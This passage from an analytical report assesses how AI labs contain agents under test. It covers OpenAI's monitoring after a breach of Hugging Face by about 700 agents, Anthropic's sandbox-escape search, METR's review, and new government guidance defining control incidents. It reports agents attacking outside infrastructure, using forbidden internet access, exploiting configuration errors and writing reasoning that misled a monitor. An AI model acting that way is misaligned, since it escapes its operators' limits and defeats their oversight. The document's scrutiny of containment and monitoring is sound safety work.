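OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face breach also doesn't show that the monitor would catch a different kind of attack. During the investigation, the company used hindsight to make the monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved, so it seems to have tested the monitor on the same incident it had used to improve it. OpenAI gives no rate of false alarms either. A fairer test would mix new, simulated attacks into ordinary runs and count both the attacks the monitor missed and the harmless runs it flagged.

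OpenAI estimates that production settings can cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but this estimate is also retrospective, because the company created the test after the incident. OpenAI is inconsistent about which product's settings it used, naming ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another.

Even if the estimate is right, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a large evaluation. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so the same reduction would have left about seven. They would have had far less help from one another, but a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials. Production settings are therefore useful alongside a sealed environment, but they don't adequately replace it.

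Anthropic searched the records of recent evaluations of unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach a forbidden outside system. It did find settings errors that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. These findings are reassuring about the runs it checked, but most of those runs took place before the new safeguards, so the search provides little evidence about whether the safeguards work. Anthropic has not published any results from partners that follow its new practices.

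METR's October 2026 review found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In August, it had begun requiring software to check the reasoning of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they used tools in training or evaluations. Monitoring more runs closes the simplest gap, which is runs that no monitor covers. But an agent's written reasoning may still mislead the monitor, as Mythos 5's did.

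### Towards shared standards

Shared guidance on test environments is very recent. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, published advice on evaluations, but it referred readers to other documents for how to configure a sandbox. By mid-November, the US and Australian governments had both published guidance on containing agents under test.

NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten voluntary practices, from preparing for an incident to reporting it. The practices include most of the safeguards in the lamp shop test: a written scope, limited access, a short list of permitted network addresses and a quick way to stop agents. The agencies also advise labs to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, a more cautious assumption than those behind the July tests.

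Their most useful addition may be the definition of a *control incident*, which occurs when agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits their operator set. Agencies usually define a security incident by the harm to a system or its data, but this definition depends on what the agents did. An agent's unauthorised internet access could therefore count even if no outside organisation was harmed. With a definition like this, OpenAI's staff might have treated the forbidden internet access they saw in May as an incident. The three bodies also define near-misses, so that labs can learn from failed escape attempts.

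The Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials and warns labs not to rely only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. That warning also applies to Anthropic's preferred wording, which works only if the model follows it.

In August, Irregular promised an open white paper on safe testing, including standards for internet access, but gave no publication date. OpenAI has said it will take part. Woodward told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", because Irregular had not said who would make each change, by when, or how anyone could check it.

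The same problem affects much of the voluntary guidance. The UK's AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to develop practices with companies that could later inform formal standards, but is not trying to make them mandatory. OpenAI goes further in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, where it calls on governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control. Such a rule would have more effect if an outside inspector could try to escape the sandbox, much as an assessor of payment card systems must inspect the network settings as well as the written policy.
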